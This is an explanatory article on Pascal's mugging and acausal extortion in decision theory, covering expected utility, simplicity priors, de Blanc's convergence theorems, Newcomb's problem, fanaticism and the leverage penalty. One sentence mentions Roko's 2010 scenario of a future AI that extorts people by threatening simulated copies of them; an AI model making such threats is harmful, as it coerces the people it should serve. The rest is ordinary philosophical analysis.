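# Pascal's mugging and acausal extortion in decision theory

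## The two problems and the ideas needed to state them

Pascal's mugging and acausal extortion are two problems in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger makes a demand and supports it with a very improbable claim about enormous stakes. In acausal extortion, the supposed threat comes from an agent with whom the decider has no contact, and the threat can influence the decider only because the decider thinks about what that agent would do. Most people would dismiss both, but philosophers have found it hard to explain why that is the rational response.

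### Five dollars, or a very large number of people

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the first problem. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagined a stranger who asks him for five dollars and threatens, if he refuses, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced the arrow notation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows build a tower of exponents, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow step, which makes 3↑↑↑3 a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. That number has far more digits than the known universe has atoms. The stranger's number has a fourth arrow and equals 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

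The number matters because of the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the probability of each by its value to the agent, and adds up the products. The sum is the act's expected utility:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The agent then picks the act with the highest sum. Paying the stranger costs five dollars for certain. If the agent refuses, there is some probability p that 3↑↑↑↑3 people die. The expected loss, p times 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, is small only if p is almost unimaginably small.

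Yudkowsky points out that a common way of assigning probabilities does not make p that small. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking account of a given observation, and many theorists want a prior that favours simple hypotheses. In Solomonoff induction, the best-known formal version, a hypothesis whose shortest computer program takes K bits gets a probability of about 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves the probability. But this probability depends only on the program's length, not on its running time or memory use, and a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3. Adding another arrow lengthens the description by a few bits, which divides the probability by a modest factor but multiplies the number of people by a vastly larger one.

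Yudkowsky grants that the rest of the stranger's story takes many bits to describe, which lowers its probability. It requires that our world be a simulation, that whoever runs it can perform arbitrarily large computations, and that this stranger be in touch with them. Suppose the full description took a billion bits. The probability would then be roughly 1 divided by a number with 300 million digits. A tower of four threes has more than three trillion digits, so it more than offsets that low probability, and the stranger's number is incomparably larger than that tower.

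One reply is that refusing might just as easily save all those people. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one reader pointed out that typing a random string of letters could, for all anyone knows, cause an equally vast catastrophe, yet nobody stops typing for that reason. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which is enough to bring the problem back. Unless the probabilities on the two sides cancel exactly, the remaining difference, however small, is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 and determines the decision. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and that he had no satisfactory solution.

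### Bostrom's version, and the difference from Pascal's wager

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) rewrote the case as a dialogue with sums that a reader can check. A mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal in which Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and the mugger returns the next day with a multiple of that amount. Pascal puts the chance that the man keeps his promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal still declines, sensibly, because a man who might possibly return with 100 livres is much less likely to return with 20,000.

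The mugger then changes currency. Pascal admits that he values happy days of life without any upper limit, that he counts twice as many days as twice as good, and that he applies no discount for risk or delay. The mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have the power to grant any finite quantity of happiness. Pascal gives this a probability of one in a quadrillion. To the further claim that the mugger has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant, he gives one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. At 10 quadrillion extra days the bargain would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

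(1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no fault with a surplus of nearly 100, and hands over his wallet.

If Pascal made a mistake in the arithmetic, it was likely in the second probability. When the mugger offered money, Pascal lowered his estimate as the promise grew. When the mugger offered happy days, Pascal gave one probability for every promise, so the mugger only had to pick a large enough number. The argument about short programs gives a reason to think that even a careful agent, who lowers the estimate each time, might not be able to lower it fast enough.

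Both cases take their name from Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite loss from believing in God. Much criticism of the wager concerns infinity. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to answer because one can imagine a god who rewards unbelief for every god who rewards belief, and argue that their supposedly infinite expected values cancel. Finite expected values do not cancel so easily. In Bostrom's version, Pascal raises doubts about infinite values at the last moment, and the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite". Rejecting the wager because infinite value makes no sense therefore does not answer the mugger.

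Infinity does return, less obviously, in the sum over hypotheses that defines expected utility. The mathematician Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that, under a prior of the kind described above, a computable utility function gives every act a definite expected utility if and only if the function has an upper and a lower bound. For unbounded functions, he constructed a series of hypotheses whose stakes grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the running total never settles, although each outcome in it is finite. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extended the result to policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation the agent might make. An agent with a prior of this type and an unbounded, computable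 utility function over what it perceives cannot rank its policies by expected utility at all. Neither proof involves a mugger. On these assumptions, the agent's prior already contains the hypotheses that cause the trouble, and a mugger only draws attention to one of them.

### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

The formula for expected utility uses the probability of an outcome *if* an act is performed. Pascal's mugging can be discussed without examining what that "if" means, and usually the meaning is clear. A student who studies raises her chance of passing the exam, and her studying is also evidence that she will pass. But an act can be evidence of an outcome without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it doesn't cause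 the next toss to do so.

The two readings give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. It involves a predictor, an agent that acts on a reliable forecast of what the decider will do. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the decider would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has been right 99% of the time and has already left. The decider may take the opaque box or both boxes.

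| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act she would most like to learn she had performed. EDT favours taking one box, because if she learns that she took one box, she can be 99% confident that it is full. Her expected winnings are $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both.

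Under causal decision theory (CDT), one chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. This means taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what the opaque box contains, and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

Both sides accept each other's arithmetic and agree that people who take one box generally leave richer. They disagree about whether that makes taking one box rational. Some later theories, including updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), approach this question by evaluating policies or decision procedures instead of single acts.

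The same structure can arise between two ordinary people, without a predictor, which can seem contrived. Two psychological twins, who reason alike and know it, sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, they get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect; a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each twin faces the table above, with "cooperate" in place of "take one box" and "the other twin cooperates" in place of the favourable forecast. A causal decision theorist defects and an evidential decision theorist cooperates, for the same reasons as before. The twins never communicate, so any evidence that one twin's decision provides about the other's comes only from their thinking alike.

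### Threats, offers and the baseline between them

Yudkowsky's stranger makes a threat, while Bostrom's mugger makes an offer after discovering that he has no gun. On the usual distinction, as Kiener states it in *Coercion*, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline, a hypothetical course of events to compare the outcome with.

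The choice of baseline can change whether a proposal counts as an offer or a threat. Kiener takes the standard example from Nozick, who also wrote about coercion in 1969. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day he tells the slave that he will not beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain thing today. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since the owner should not be beating anyone. Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline, which makes the proposal a threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer thought that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

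In decision theory, a threat is a conditional commitment to make another agent worse off, intended to change what that agent does. "Worse off" usually means worse off than if the threatener had left the agent alone. The article *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple numerical example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 from Bob in exchange for not pressing it.

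| | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |

This fits the conditions for extortion in *extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Alice does best if Bob surrenders, but Bob does worse by surrendering than if she had never threatened him. Carrying out the threat hurts Alice, so she would not press the button for its own sake. It also leaves Bob worse off than if there had been no threat, which distinguishes extortion from hard bargaining, where a buyer who walks out because the price is too high leaves the seller where he started.

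In real disputes the parties often disagree about the default, the first row of the table. The same post cites the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each side could therefore see the other as departing from the default.

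*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more radical doubt. By the time Bob is deciding whether to pay, Alice has made her threat, and neither of them can still reach the outcome in which she makes none. It is unclear why an impossible outcome should determine what kind of situation Bob is in. The post suggests that "blackmail" may be what it feels like when one's mind advises against cooperating, and not a property of the decision problem. One reader replied that there is at least a practical difference between blackmail and trade, because he wants people who make threats to pick someone else and people who want to trade to pick him. This is a good reply, but it no longer rests on payoffs alone, since it also depends on how the other agent decides whom to approach.

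### A threat without contact

Acausal extortion is a supposed threat from an agent that has no causal contact with its target. The threat can influence the target only because the target reasons about what the agent would do, while the agent supposedly reasons about the target in the same way.

An interaction is "acausal" when the agents have no causal influence on each other and only reason about each other, as with the twins. Acausal trade is the friendly counterpart of acausal extortion. LessWrong's page *Acausal Trade* describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, perhaps without any direct evidence that the other exists. The LessWrong question *is acausal extortion possible* describes extortion as one agent using a penalty to influence the other.

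If Alice and Bob have no contact, Alice cannot tell Bob about the button, so Bob must work out for himself that someone like Alice might exist, what she would want and what she would do if he refused. She cannot reach his money either, so she must control something else he cares about. In the scenario from the LessWrong question, this is a large number of simulated copies of the target, whom an alien will torture, and the target cannot rule out being one of them. Alice also cannot watch what Bob does, so she has to predict it, as Newcomb's predictor does. In the most notorious version, which a LessWrong user called Roko posted in 2010, a future artificial intelligence takes Alice's role. Whether any such arrangement could work is disputed, and *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for readers whom the idea distresses, maintains that it does not work on human beings.

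In both problems, a possibility supplied by another agent moves someone to act with little or no ordinary evidence for it, but the difficulty has different sources. The mugger speaks to Pascal in person and can see whether he gets the wallet. If Pascal thought the man had an even chance of delivering, paying would be an ordinary, favorable gamble, so the difficulty comes entirely from the improbability. In acausal extortion, the difficulty remains even if the other agent is probable. Bob could be certain that Alice exists and still not see how a payment she will never observe could affect what she does, or why she would spend $500 to punish a refusal that she can only predict. If Alice could telephone him, that part of the puzzle would disappear, and he would face an ordinary threat.

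## The view that one should pay if the expected value says so

An agent who maximizes expected utility and sets no upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be pays the mugger once the stakes are large enough. Few philosophers have defended that result, and those who accepted it mostly did so because the expected-utility formula required it. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for it without relying on the formula. The paper defends fanaticism, the view that for any probability above zero and any modest good, some finite value is so large that having that chance of it is better than having the modest good for certain.

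Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000. She can buy bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or she can fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, such computers could sustain blissful lives without end. On Wilkinson's view, funding the research is better, even if the chance that the donation makes the difference is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

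Wilkinson is arguing about moral value, which he assumes adds up across lives without limit. He is more cautious about someone who gambles only with his own life. Such a person will die long before he has repeated the gamble often enough to be likely to win, and Wilkinson thinks it quite appropriate for him to care how his one life actually goes. So the case for paying fits Yudkowsky's stranger, who threatens other people, better than it fits Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal extra days of life.

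### A chain of acceptable trades

Nicholas Beckstead devised the simplest argument for fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell as a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

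| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 sextillion |

Each trade looks favorable, but after 50,000 of them the person has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

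The expected number of years grows almost tenfold with each trade, but the argument needs only two weaker premises. The first, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some fixed fraction, slightly below one, such that a large enough increase in a prize always makes up for multiplying its probability by that fraction. The second is transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Because the fraction stays the same at every step, enough trades will bring the probability below any level above zero. Wilkinson's chain starts with one life saved for certain and multiplies the probability by 0.999999 each time. After about 37 million trades, the probability is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is what Bostrom's Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise.

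Many people will feel that the end of the chain is absurd and that some premise must be false. Wilkinson answers that people judge low probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Someone who treats 1% as zero is making a mistake, so her feeling that she may ignore far smaller chances deserves little trust. This is a fair point, but it also counts against the chain, because the later trades involve judging payoffs with thousands of digits, which Beckstead and Thomas admit people can hardly comprehend.

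Wilkinson concedes that one could reject Minimal Trade-Offs and consider doing so only a minor drawback. Most of the debate is about how serious that drawback is.

### The price of stopping

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Their term "reckless" means almost the same as Wilkinson's "fanatical". A ranking is timid if, at some point, no finite increase in a payoff makes up for a tiny drop in its probability, however strictly one defines "tiny".

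Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show that timidity requires more than ordinary prudence about enormous payoffs. The raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer redesigns the mechanism to save 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. That is plainly an improvement. She then redesigns it to save 100,000, or 998 when it malfunctions. After 1,000 redesigns, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 9.9%, and nobody when it malfunctions. If each redesign was an improvement, the larger payoff makes up for the drop in probability from 10% to 9.9%. Anyone who denies this must say that one of the redesigns was no improvement, although each multiplied the likely number of survivors by ten and saved only one fewer person in a rare malfunction.

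Timidity also makes choices depend on events they cannot affect. Suppose that a thousand people will come into existence in a distant galaxy if a certain event happens there. One project on Earth would create a trillion times as many people if that same event happens. A rival project would create only a thousand, and only if a different event happens, which is a trillion times less likely. The larger project seems obviously better. Across the whole universe, however, the larger project gives some chance of an enormous population, while the rival gives a very slightly higher chance of a thousand people. A timid theory must at some point refuse to prefer the enormous population in a pair like this, and the reason it then doesn't favour the larger project is the possible existence of people in a galaxy nobody can reach.

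Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of all 50,000 trades and still think the last ticket is worse than the first. But then no ticket is best, because each is worse than some other. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept this, although they grant that their paradox is a reason to take it more seriously. Dropping transitivity may not be enough either. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that the intuitions against fanaticism, taken in full generality, conflict with acyclicity, a weaker requirement that only rules out "better than" running in a circle. Tarsney's other two premises are a minimal dominance principle and the claim that any outcome could be made better or worse.

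Wilkinson adds a dilemma about scale. Suppose that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Is a large enough prize at those odds better than saving one life for certain? If so, multiplying both payoffs by 1,000 reverses the verdict, although the two choices have the same structure. If not, there are two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even the most trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both answers more absurd than fanaticism. Someone who thinks that additional lives add less and less to the utility of an outcome can accept the first answer, so the dilemma has most force for people who share Wilkinson's view that each life always counts the same.

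The argument Wilkinson considers his strongest involves archaeology. Suppose a woman prefers a modest certain good to a tiny chance of a vast one. Her choice cannot affect what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, but she is very unsure how good or bad life was there, and the value of those lives is part of the total value of the world. The modest good raises the total to a given level only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short, while the risky option, if it succeeds, can make up a huge shortfall. If her uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, the risky option is at least as likely as the modest good to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some. Such an option is better according to stochastic dominance, a principle that even many critics of expected utility accept, so she should take the risk.

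But suppose she first spends years on research and learns exactly how good those ancient lives were. She can then add the same known amount to both options. Wilkinson argues that this should not change how they compare, so the risky option is again no better than the safe one. She could have predicted this before she started, whatever the research revealed. Wilkinson thinks it deeply irrational to hold a preference that one knows any discovery would overturn. A fanatic avoids the problem here because she preferred the risky option from the start.

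### The price of going on

Fanatics also face paradoxes, and the best known comes from the St Petersburg gamble. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on, doubling with each toss. Each possible prize contributes 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite.

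Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble from fanaticism alone, without the expected-value formula. Given any first prize, fanaticism guarantees a second so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A single gamble then offers all the later prizes, each at its own probability. This gamble is at least as good as any one of those chances alone, and each chance is better than the prize before it, so the gamble is better than every prize it could yield. Someone who plays it will be disappointed whatever she wins and would give up her winnings to play again.

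This view also favors gambling on infinite payoffs, because if a tiny chance of a sufficiently long happy life is better than any certain good, the same chance of an endless happy life must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that nobody can produce infinite value. They can build a superb but finite utopia or keep looking for a way to produce infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue as their hopes fade, because they will never be completely certain that it will fail. Bostrom's mugger claimed only finite powers to reassure Pascal, but if Pascal is a fanatic, the mugger could have offered him an endless happy life from the start.

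It may be hard to avoid these problems by merely doubting fanaticism. Some philosophers recommend treating uncertainty about what is valuable like any other uncertainty, by maximizing expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that, if the agent also respects any verdict on which all the theories she takes seriously agree, her utility function will be a weighted sum of the utility functions of those theories:

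u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Suppose an agent handles moral uncertainty by adding up the utilities that different theories assign, giving each theory a positive weight. If one theory has no upper limit on utility, the sum has none either, and the agent is a fanatic however little she believes that theory. One can read this as a reason to pay the mugger or as an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way. The second reading seems more reasonable, since otherwise the bare possibility that fanaticism is true could make anyone a fanatic.

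### Russell's objection

Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the principles behind two of these arguments count against fanaticism when stated in full generality.

The galaxy argument relies on the idea that distant people whom we cannot affect should make no difference to our choices. The general principle, called separability, is that if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when the same distant gamble is added to both. Russell tests the principle with three gambles whose prizes are numbers of happy lives. W is the St Petersburg gamble. X and Y use the same coin tosses as W, plus one bonus toss. If the bonus toss lands heads, X yields 1 life and Y yields 1 less than twice W's prize. If it lands tails, X and Y swap prizes. The table shows the first two prizes of W.

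| | Bonus heads, W yields 2 | Bonus heads, W yields 4 | Bonus tails, W yields 2 | Bonus tails, W yields 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Two copies of W | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Taken alone, X yields 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 lives with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. W yields one more life than X at each of these probabilities, so W is better than X, and it is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must then be better than X here and Y there. Yet the two combinations produce the same number of lives however the coins land. If only the number of lives matters, one must give up either separability or stochastic dominance, and Russell keeps stochastic dominance.

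Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument fails in a similar way. It relies on the principle that one option is not better than another if it would not be better given any possible answer to some question. Russell considers a fanatic who can play either of two independent St Petersburg-style gambles and prefers the one with slightly larger prizes. But if she learns which prize that gamble will give, the prize will be finite, and the other gamble, still unplayed, is at least as good as any finite prize. So she too has a preference that she knows any answer would overturn. Wilkinson made this objection to people who reject fanaticism, but it applies equally to people who accept it, and the premises of his argument are jointly inconsistent.

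Defenders can retreat to weaker principles. Separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance, and Russell proves that with modest further assumptions it still leads to fanaticism. But it is hard to find a reason to accept the restricted principle that is not equally a reason to accept the general one. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and writes that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange". His results remove much of the advantage that Wilkinson claimed, because each side must now give up principles that looked obvious.

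Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, replies to Beckstead and Thomas that nobody is obliged to choose among these options. He argues that people managed without formal decision theory for almost all of history and may set it aside when it leads to paradox. This permits refusing the mugger but leaves open which of the plausible principles is false.

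### A mugger without magic

The stories about magic powers and the Seventh Dimension may make paying look sillier than it is. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces them with ordinary claims about the future. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines but is £2 short on its electricity bill, and the vaccine will be ready in time if Pascal buys the stranger a pint.

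Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. Supposing it is real, he gives the brewery story one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion for the two together. He has also checked the literature on humanity's prospects and accepts that, if humanity survives, about ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth:

(1 ÷ 1 quadrillion) × 10 quadrillion = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, which reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. An average life has 20,000 days, so a tenth is 2,000 days (Balfour's mugger mistakenly says 200). That is still a lot for the price of a pint, so Pascal pays.

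The mugger then warns Pascal that he will be mugged every waking moment for the rest of his life, because everything he does has some minute effect on the chance of human extinction. If he drives to the shop near an embassy, he might collide with an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. If he goes to the other shop, he supports a business with bright orange packaging, which might one day put a politician in a rash mood. Pascal suggests treating such risks as equal so that they cancel out. The mugger replies that the two sides almost certainly do not match exactly, which is also why the same reply to Yudkowsky's stranger failed.

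One reply to the first half of the dialogue is that a person who maximizes expected value compares the pint with everything else she could do with £2. Some other use of the money, such as a donation to pandemic research, would very likely do more to prevent extinction. The mugger shows merely that buying the pint is better than doing nothing. But this reply only changes who gets the money, and it makes the second half of the dialogue harder to answer, because Pascal must now search every option open to him for tiny differences in extinction risk that he has no means of estimating.

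### When there is no expected value to follow

Balfour's Pascal can calculate an expected value because he considers one story with a finite number of lives at stake. But de Blanc's theorem in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* shows that an agent with unbounded utility who weighs every computable hypothesis may have no expected value to calculate.

De Blanc models the world as an unknown function. The agent puts in a number representing an act and gets back a number representing an outcome. She has tried finitely many acts and knows their results. De Blanc assumes that the agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits those results. These probabilities must be bounded below by some positive computable function, though they need not be computable. Her utility function must be unbounded, and its absolute value must never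 fall below that of some unbounded computable function.

We can number all computer programs and pick an act that the agent has not yet tried. B(n) is the largest number that any program up to number n outputs when given that act. B grows so fast that, for any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. For each program whose output sets a new maximum, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis about the world that agrees with everything the agent has observed and assigns to the untried act an outcome whose utility is at least that large in absolute value.

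The floor beneath the probabilities of these hypotheses is computable, so one divided by the floor is computable too, and B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, the stakes outweigh the improbability:

P(hypothesis) × |U(outcome)| ≥ 1

A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge, so the act has no finite expected utility. The same is true of every other act she has not tried.

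This is a problem for anyone who wants to pay because of the expected value, since neither paying nor refusing has a finite expected utility and the formula therefore gives her no reason to prefer either. Looking only at the difference between the two options does not help, because the same construction can supply hypotheses under which paying has vast consequences and refusing has none. In his 2009 paper on policies, de Blanc allows for utility that is unbounded above but bounded below. The expected utility of every policy is then either undefined or positive infinity, and an agent cannot choose among policies by comparing expected utilities that are all infinite.

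Wilkinson's case for fanaticism does not depend on these sums, and his definition compares gambles with at most two outcomes each. But a real decision about a mugger involves everything else that might be true, which can give an option infinitely many possible outcomes, so a fanatic needs another rule for those options. Stochastic dominance ranks some of them. Russell cites a result by Luc Lauwers that, with unbounded utilities, nobody could write down a rule that ranks every pair of gambles and satisfies a standard independence axiom.

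De Blanc lists four assumptions that one might change. The agent could care about the world and not just her perceptions, though the sums might then still fail to converge. Her utility function could be uncomputable. She could give some computable hypotheses a probability of exactly zero. Or her utility could have an upper and a lower bound, which de Blanc thought might be the simplest change. A bound would also stop the mugger from making his offer attractive just by naming a larger number.

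## The view that a sound agent never finds the mugger's offer attractive

To justify refusing the mugger within decision theory, rather than simply calling the offer silly, an agent has to show either that paying has low expected utility or that the mugger is wrong about how to use expected utility. Her reason should not also rule out ordinary precautions, such as wearing a seat belt, since she presumably still wants to take them.

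The most natural reply is that the mugger becomes less believable as he promises more, as the philosopher Peter Baumann argued in 2009 in answer to Bostrom. According to *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, this reply fails because the mugger would use the same magic for a large reward as for a small one, so Pascal has no reason to doubt the larger promise more. A commenter objected that Pascal's initial probability covers all the promises the man might make, so he should revise it once he hears the actual one. For example, Pascal might give one chance in 10³⁰ that the man has magic and will keep any promise he makes, but if the man then promises an easy card trick, the man will probably manage it.

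So the probability may fall as the promise grows, but, as *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging*, an online essay, points out, it has to fall at least as fast as the reward rises. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to show how hard it is to choose a suitable rule in advance. Their Pascal decides that his chance of receiving x days of bliss is

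1 ÷ (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

Pascal's formula keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day, however large x is. But then the mugger's boss appears, and Pascal learns that 2ˣ others are silently promising him the same x days. The expected reward now grows without limit as x increases. Pascal can include 2ˣ in his formula to limit the expected reward again, but he admits that he would be choosing the formula only because it protects his wallet. He needs an independent reason for the probability to fall as fast as the total promised reward grows.

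### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a reason. If one person's decision settles the fate of N others, only about one in N of the people involved is the person deciding. Before seeing any evidence about who she is, an agent should therefore assign a probability of about 1/N to being that person. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this a leverage penalty. He allows for shared responsibility by supposing that up to 10 people's decisions can settle one outcome and that up to 10 such decisions can settle one person's fate, which raises the maximum probability to 100/N.

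With the simple figure of 1/N, the size of the promise drops out:

(1 ÷ N) × N lives = 1 life

The mugger can now add as many arrows as he likes without improving his offer. But one life for five dollars is still a bargain, and Yudkowsky imagines the victim haggling. She offers a penny to save 1/500 as many people. The probability is 500 times higher for the smaller number, so she now expects to save one life for a penny. To prevent this, he combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, 2⁻ᴷ for a story of K bits:

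2⁻ᴷ × (1 ÷ N) × N lives = 2⁻ᴷ lives

A 100-bit story is then worth less than 10⁻³⁰ of a life. Yudkowsky expects that combining the leverage and complexity penalties will also deal with de Blanc's problem of sums that do not converge. Under the leverage penalty alone, every possible N would add one expected life to the total, but the complexity penalty makes the terms shrink.

Hanson's reasoning seems to require many people, but Bostrom's mugger offers his reward to Pascal alone. Yudkowsky says that one can count points in a causal network instead of people, so one could presumably count the days of Pascal's life. If Pascal lives for 1,000 quadrillion more days, the day in the alley is only one of them, and it would be surprising for him to find himself on exactly that day.

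### What the penalty does to evidence

Yudkowsky's main objection to the penalty is that no evidence could ever overcome it. In his example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). When the victim refuses, the mugger's clothes turn into robes filled with tiny galaxies, a fiery gap opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream. The victim still refuses, because she started from a probability of one in a googolplex. On Yudkowsky's most generous estimate, everything a human brain can take in over a century could change the odds by a factor of at most 1 followed by 10²⁶ zeros, far too little to overcome that starting probability. He calls such a person Pascal's Muggle, after the Harry Potter word for non-magical people.

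A few days later, a colleague at the victim's physics institute brings her simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The victim calculates that, if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. People alive today could then affect all those lives by causing or preventing human extinction, so she concludes that the equations must be false. This case is worse for the penalty than the one in the alley. Few people mind dismissing a wizard, but here the victim rejects a well-supported physical theory because of a moral calculation about leverage.

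The problem arises only for extraordinarily large numbers. Yudkowsky takes the reachable universe to have room for about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, whose fate may depend on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The penalty makes the prior probability of being one of those humans about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain about a million bits every second. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that, on Hanson's view, humanity should start by giving itself less than one chance in hundreds of billions of doing anything about global warming. Humanity should indeed start there, but about 40 bits of evidence are enough to overcome odds of a trillion to one. The essay's other objection is harder to answer. If the universe contains infinitely many people, everyone in it could be in a position to affect N others, and counting people gives no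 reason for the figure 1/N. Yudkowsky suspects that infinity is the source of the problem in such cases.

For numbers like a googolplex, he considers a victim who keeps the tiny prior but updates on what she sees. Suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth:

(10⁹ ÷ N) × N lives = 1 billion lives

She pays, though she remains almost certain that the mugger is lying. The amount she will pay now depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number he names, which seems right. But Yudkowsky finds the reasoning suspiciously clever, and it corrects only her actions, not her beliefs. The physicist, for example, could work hard to protect the googolplex of people in her colleague's theory while still insisting that the theory is false.

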